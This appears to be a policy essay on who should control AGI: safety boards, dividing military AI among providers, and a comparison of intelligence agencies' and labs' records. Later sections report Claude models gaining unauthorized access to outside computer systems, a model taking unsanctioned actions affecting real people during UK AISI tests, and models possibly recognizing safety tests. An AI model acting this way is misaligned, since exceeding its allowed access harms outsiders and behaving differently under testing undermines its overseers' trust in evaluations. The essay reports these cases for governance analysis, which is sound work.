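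If a president ordered training to continue without a board vote, the staff would be unusually well placed to refuse. They would only need to know whether the board had voted, whereas most doubtful orders require a soldier or technician to make a judgment about intelligence reports or the Constitution. A court could also rule more easily because the president would be defying a statute, though someone would still have to bring the case.

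A president could get around the board by replacing its members. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* does not say who could dismiss a member. On a five-member board that needed four votes to approve a run, two members could block it. If the president could fire those two and install acting members, the vote would pass and the approval would look lawful. Congress would need to set rules for members' terms, dismissal and replacement when it wrote the law.

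The workers' power to pause training is more fragile. Hastings-Woodhouse asks Congress to put the board's authority into law but does not ask the same for the pause. If the pause were only a project rule, the project's head could cancel it with a memo. Staff could then complain through a dissent channel, where a panel from outside their chain of command would hear the complaint and a colleague could speak for them to keep them anonymous. They could also go to an inspector general. But the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress only twice a year, through the secretary of defense, which is too slow for an urgent complaint. The public version of the report also leaves out anything that might threaten national security.

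Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately leaves a larger gap by limiting the board as far as possible to technical safety, partly so that the board does not become too powerful itself. A footnote puts the risk of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. Because the board is designed to stop dangerous AI, it might never stop a president from misusing a model that works reliably. If the president wanted to use a finished model to search Americans' private messages for disloyalty, access to the messages might require a vote, but the board would be deciding whether the model was safe to connect to them, and a reliable surveillance system could pass.

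She does want the project to plan for a coup by insiders, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention as possible responses. Both might work against a project head, but if the president were part of the coup, one of the plotters would command the military.

The main drawback is delay, which might be long. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody knew how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more advanced than the models of 2025, so a project that followed her rules would have to wait until researchers worked out how. She thinks it should accept the delay. A president who had founded the project to beat China would be tempted to lower the standard instead.

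There are smaller drawbacks as well. A foreign agent on the staff could sabotage the project by halting training, which is why longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Human review also becomes more work as AI takes over the research. If AI made development 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of review, so she wants a hard limit on the acceleration.

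### Keeping AI power divided

Forethought is the most concerned that a leader could replace reluctant people with obedient AI, a danger that Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside. In 2025 it advised governments to oversee frontier AI projects more closely and to require developers to adopt safeguards against coups. It also advised them to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup, and to buy military AI from several independent providers.

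Providers have to be independent in the AI they use, not only in who owns them. Five companies might build the Pentagon's drones, but if all five used one project's AI to design and fly them, a hidden loyalty in that AI could affect every drone. Merging the labs would therefore make it very hard for the Pentagon to buy from independent providers, even if it still had many contractors.

If a government centralizes AI development anyway, Forethought prefers that it partner with companies rather than nationalize them, and wants legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries to oversee the project. Forethought would also give trusted outsiders, including legislators from more than one party, the same access to powerful strategic AI as the head of state. Members of Congress could use that access to look for flaws in a president's plan.

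Forethought expects safeguards that divide control of autonomous weapons among officers to last longer, because the officers would notice an attempt to end this arrangement and have a reason to fight it. If the president ordered all the weapons placed under one loyal commander, for example, the officers who had shared control would lose authority. They might still give way to a president who could fire them.

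It suggested that contracts could help in a similar way, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. The Anthropic dispute showed that this may be a weak check when the government can buy from another supplier. Using several suppliers protects the government from one with a hidden agenda, but it also makes one with honest objections easier to replace. The same limits would have to appear in every supplier's contract or, preferably, in a law.

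Divided control has drawbacks. A government that keeps the labs separate might give up a slower race, more spending on safety and better protection against theft. Orders that need several approvals take longer, which could matter in a war. Wider access to powerful AI creates more chances for leaks and misuse, so Forethought would keep military capabilities within a few government bodies. It also warns that clumsy safeguards are easier to remove, because a leader who wants to remove them can truthfully say that they delay the work.

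Hastings-Woodhouse's board and Forethought's legislative oversight would work fairly well together. The board could decide whether a model was safe to train, and a committee of Congress with its own technical staff could examine what the president used it for. Legislators would have the most leverage to insist on both before they approved the multiyear contracts the commission asked for. Once the companies had the money and the data centers were running, a president could veto any new restriction.

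## Whether security agencies or lab leaders are safer holders of AGI

Aschenbrenner prefers a government project because he trusts American institutions more than he trusts any chief executive. But trust can mean several things. A safe holder of AGI would answer to the law and have a leader who could be removed. It would also need good incentives, tight security against foreign spies, openness to outside scrutiny, and staff who understood the technology. Security agencies do better on some of these and labs on others.

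### Domestic spying before 1976

From the 1930s to the 1970s, the agencies had broad powers to watch Americans and very little outside supervision. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists, in violation of its charter. The Senate set up an inquiry under Senator Frank Church. His committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*.

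The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) gives the scale of the spying.

| Agency | Activity | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Opened and photographed letters | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters |
| FBI | Opened and photographed letters | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Obtained private telegrams from three companies | 1947–1975 | Millions of telegrams |
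| Army | Kept intelligence files on Americans | Mid-1960s–1971 | About 100,000 people |
| Internal Revenue Service | Kept intelligence files | 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 people and groups |

The FBI also kept a list of people to round up in a national emergency, which at one point had at least 26,000 names. It investigated the NAACP for more than 25 years over possible Communist ties, although a report in the first year found that the civil rights group tended to avoid Communist activities. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 attempt to get approval for more illegal spying, said the targets could shift from the "kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign" and then to anyone with a political opponent's bumper sticker.

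Presidents of both parties used the agencies for political purposes. Franklin Roosevelt had the FBI keep the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy. Lyndon Johnson had it run name checks on his critics and on staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964.

The agencies also kept secrets from people they were supposed to inform. The Church Committee found that they had sometimes started improper programs on their own initiative and concealed them from their superiors. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) describes one CIA program, MKUltra, in which experimenters gave Americans high doses of LSD. The Sixth Floor Museum's *Church Committee Report* adds that the CIA recruited organized crime for a plot to kill Fidel Castro, and that the CIA, FBI and Secret Service withheld information from the official inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination.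 A president who wanted to run an AGI project properly might therefore not know what it was doing.

The Church Committee made 96 recommendations, and several reforms followed. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976. Two years later, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set up a special court to approve wiretaps in intelligence cases. Congress also limited FBI directors to ten years, after J. Edgar Hoover had run the bureau from 1924 until his death in 1972. Few people faced punishment. In 1980, a jury convicted two former FBI officials of authorizing illegal break-ins, but President Reagan pardoned both the next year.

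### What the surveillance court found later

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans, without individual warrants. The FBI can then search the results for an American's messages, also without a warrant. The surveillance court reviews the program's general rules rather than each target.

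In May 2023 the court unsealed an opinion on those searches. McBrien (2023), in *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse*, reported that the FBI had used the database improperly 278,000 times. Analysts had searched for 133 people arrested in connection with the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers later found that only eight of the donor search terms had a plausible link to foreign government activity, according to NCJA, a criminal justice association.

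The Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that FBI officials blamed the violations on a misunderstanding with Justice Department lawyers and said they had already fixed the problems. The bureau's warrantless searches of Americans' communications fell significantly in 2022, according to National Review, which gives the officials' account some support. The privacy group EPIC (2023) noted that the court had called the violations "persistent and widespread" but still approved the FBI's revised rules. A writer at Just Security objected that the FBI has little incentive to avoid large violations if the court imposes no consequences.

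The reforms gave outsiders a way to discover abuses, but it depends on the executive branch releasing the FISA court's opinions. In March 2026 the court renewed its approval of the Section 702 surveillance program in an opinion that reportedly describes "major compliance problems". Congress let Section 702 expire in June, but the surveillance has continued under the court's order. By 24 September, the government was almost two weeks past its legal deadline to declassify the opinion, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The public cannot judge how serious the violations were until it can read the opinion.

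EPIC sued the office of the director of national intelligence on 24 November to obtain the opinion. The director, Jay Clayton, also leads the government's AI task force.

### Removing a leader

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a safer AGI project relies on inspectors general, watchdogs inside federal departments who report to both Congress and the department's head. On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 of them, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department, two departments likely to run such a project. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the firings were unlawful, but she did not reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice and fire them again. In 1981, before the notice rule existed, Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, though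 he rehired some.

A month after the 2025 firings, Hegseth replaced the military's top lawyers too. A president can remove the officials who check an agency much more easily than those officials can remove the president.

Agencies can, however, remove their own negligent leaders. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. After this and another blunder, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force secretary and its top general in June 2008. Gates had the president's support, but nobody in the chain of command could have forced out a president.

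OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he had cited that power as a safeguard, saying in a June 2023 interview, "The board can fire me." The board fired him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. A law firm hired by the company later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

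Aschenbrenner treats Altman's return to OpenAI after the board fired him as proof that lab governance collapses under pressure. It is strong evidence that a board's legal authority can have little effect if the staff and the main investor side with the chief executive. But the staff won because OpenAI needed them. If AI had already replaced most of the researchers, the outcome would have depended on whether the AI systems obeyed the board or Altman. Automation could therefore strengthen a board or make a chief executive impossible to remove.

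### What outsiders can see inside a lab

Labs publish much more about their most dangerous work than intelligence agencies do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, sets out the company's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, along with weaknesses in that argument. One is that the models may recognize safety tests more often than the company believes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses some embarrassing disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

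METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports and criticized them. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

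Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. METR got more access for two assessments published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redacted information could speed up other developers.

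In September, Amodei promised METR or similar evaluators access like that of employees, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees. Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, but outside scrutiny can help without it. While Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR, it found a set that its own search had missed. These revealed a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorized access to outside computer systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

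Lab employees also speak out. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Someone with a security clearance who described a classified project this way could lose the clearance and might face prosecution. Labs have tried to silence people too. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

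Regulators can compel labs to disclose information they do not volunteer. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. An AGI project inside the Pentagon would not face such demands from the commission, which polices businesses rather than other federal agencies. But the commission is not fully independent of the president. Trump fired its two Democratic members in March 2025, and Anthropic was fighting his administration in court when the inquiry began.

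Although labs currently disclose more than security agencies, the agencies have stronger legal duties to disclose. A judge can order the government to release a surveillance opinion, but the public has no similar right to the evidence Anthropic redacted. Labs can also take back voluntary promises. Critics of Anthropic point out that the latest version of its safety policy drops a commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full a reply in which Amodei defended his company's record by listing safety measures that had cost it money, such as strict filters against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly but still considers Anthropic's safety culture inadequate.

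### Incentives, secrets and technical skill

A lab's leaders have a financial reason to release models early and hide their methods from competitors. Security agencies do not need customers, but the Church Committee showed that these agencies will serve a president's political interests and sometimes their own. Commercial pressure is the bigger problem if the main danger is a rushed, misaligned model, while political pressure is the bigger problem if the main danger is a power grab.

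Agencies have a stronger case than lab leaders on security. No one is publicly known to have stolen an American nuclear weapon, or set one off without authority, since 1945. Staff who work with these weapons undergo background checks and continuing reliability reviews, and can go to prison for leaking secrets. By contrast, The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that the company had not told the public or the FBI.

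The agencies' record with digital secrets is worse, and an AI model is a digital secret. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. A year later a group called the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. North Korean hackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. If thieves took the weights of an AGI system, they could have a working copy of the system.

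Labs understand the technology better than agencies do, but their competence has limits. In all four incidents Anthropic described, a test built by the same outside partner was mistakenly connected to the open internet. Government testers have had trouble too. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during hacking exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute reported this publicly and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

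A president can also put an inexperienced person in charge. In June 2026 Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, acting director of national intelligence. Techdirt published an objection that the law creating the post requires "extensive national security expertise". The Project would probably hire many of the labs' researchers, so it need not lack technical skill. But those researchers could report to someone who could not understand their warnings.

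Neither secrecy nor skill requires the government to own the labs. Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance while keeping its own management.

### What surveys show about trust

Surveys have mostly asked about AI in general. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran one of the few that compared the military with technology companies. Zhang and other colleagues later put similar questions to AI researchers. The Pew Research Center has more recent figures, but it asked about government regulation and corporate development of AI.

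| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 US adults, June 2018 | Confidence in each organization to develop AI in the public's best interests | A fair amount or a great deal: 50% for university researchers, 49% for the US military, somewhat less for technology companies |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 AI researchers, late 2019 | Trust in each organization to shape AI in the public interest | Low for national militaries, moderate for most Western technology companies |
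| Pew, public | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly | Little or none: 62% for the government, 59% for companies |
| Pew, experts | 1,013 AI experts, August to October 2024 | The same two questions | Little or none: 53% for the government, 55% for companies |

The two older surveys predate ChatGPT and the Anthropic dispute, so the levels of trust they report may be badly out of date. The gap between the public and researchers still matters, because a military project would need those researchers. Pew's results show no clear preference for either side, and someone who distrusts the government as a regulator might still prefer it to a company as the holder of a weapon.

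### Why a good record proves little

Suppose one kind of institution behaves well out of principle, and another does so only because it expects to be caught if it misbehaves. Both will behave the same way as long as the checks on them work. So someone who starts out thinking an institution is equally likely to be either kind should still think so after forty years of good behavior under those checks.

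The agencies' record of guarding nuclear weapons is the best evidence in their favor, but it is weaker because the officers had superiors watching them and little use for a stolen bomb. The domestic spying before 1976 is a closer test of how officials would behave with AGI, because those involved had useful powers and little fear of exposure. An institution that abused a small secret power would probably be tempted by a larger one. The people and laws have changed since then, but the 278,000 improper searches occurred under the reformed system.

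The labs have shorter records than the security agencies, and they built nearly all of those records while they needed customers, investors and scarce researchers. Anthropic's leaders have never been able to ignore all of these groups at once. The company's candor about its models may reflect its principles, or it may partly reflect the need to keep the trust of people who could leave.

AGI would also remove limits that constrained past abuses. The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters over twenty years, only about 34 a day, because people had to open, photograph and index them. An AI system could read every message in the country. Reporters and investigators learned about the old programs partly from people who had worked on them, but an automated program might have almost no staff who could talk.

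### The institution, the administration or neither

Aschenbrenner thinks the government deserves trust whoever leads it, but the Church Committee's findings count against this view. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the committee concluded that intelligence abuses were not the "product of any single party, administration, or man". They continued under six presidents, so the institutions failed even under different leaders. He can reply that Congress eventually exposed the abuses and passed reforms, but by then the CIA had been opening mail for two decades. The holder of a superintelligence might need much less time to become impossible to correct.

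Others think the answer depends on the president. Some people who expect the government to take control of AGI, and see real advantages in that, still think a Trump administration would be a worse holder than Altman with absolute power. They also distinguish the cautious officials who managed nuclear deterrence for decades from the kind who ran Iran-Contra in the 1980s, when White House aides secretly arranged arms sales to Iran and used some of the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had cut off military aid. A president can choose which kind runs a project, which is a good reason to worry about who takes over and when. But a project founded under a careful president would pass to the next one with its systems already running.

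A third group, which includes Patel and Forethought, trusts neither side and wants to keep power divided, partly because rival labs can check one another. The records support this view better than the other two. Agencies and labs have different weaknesses, so each could catch some of the other's failures, for example by publishing findings that an agency would classify or demanding documents that a lab would redact.

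The main drawback of dividing power among several AGI projects is that, as Scher pointed out, each extra project is another chance to lose control of AGI. Divided power also protects the public only while those who hold it can refuse one another. An agency that can blacklist a lab for refusing its demands, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, is already partway to commanding it.
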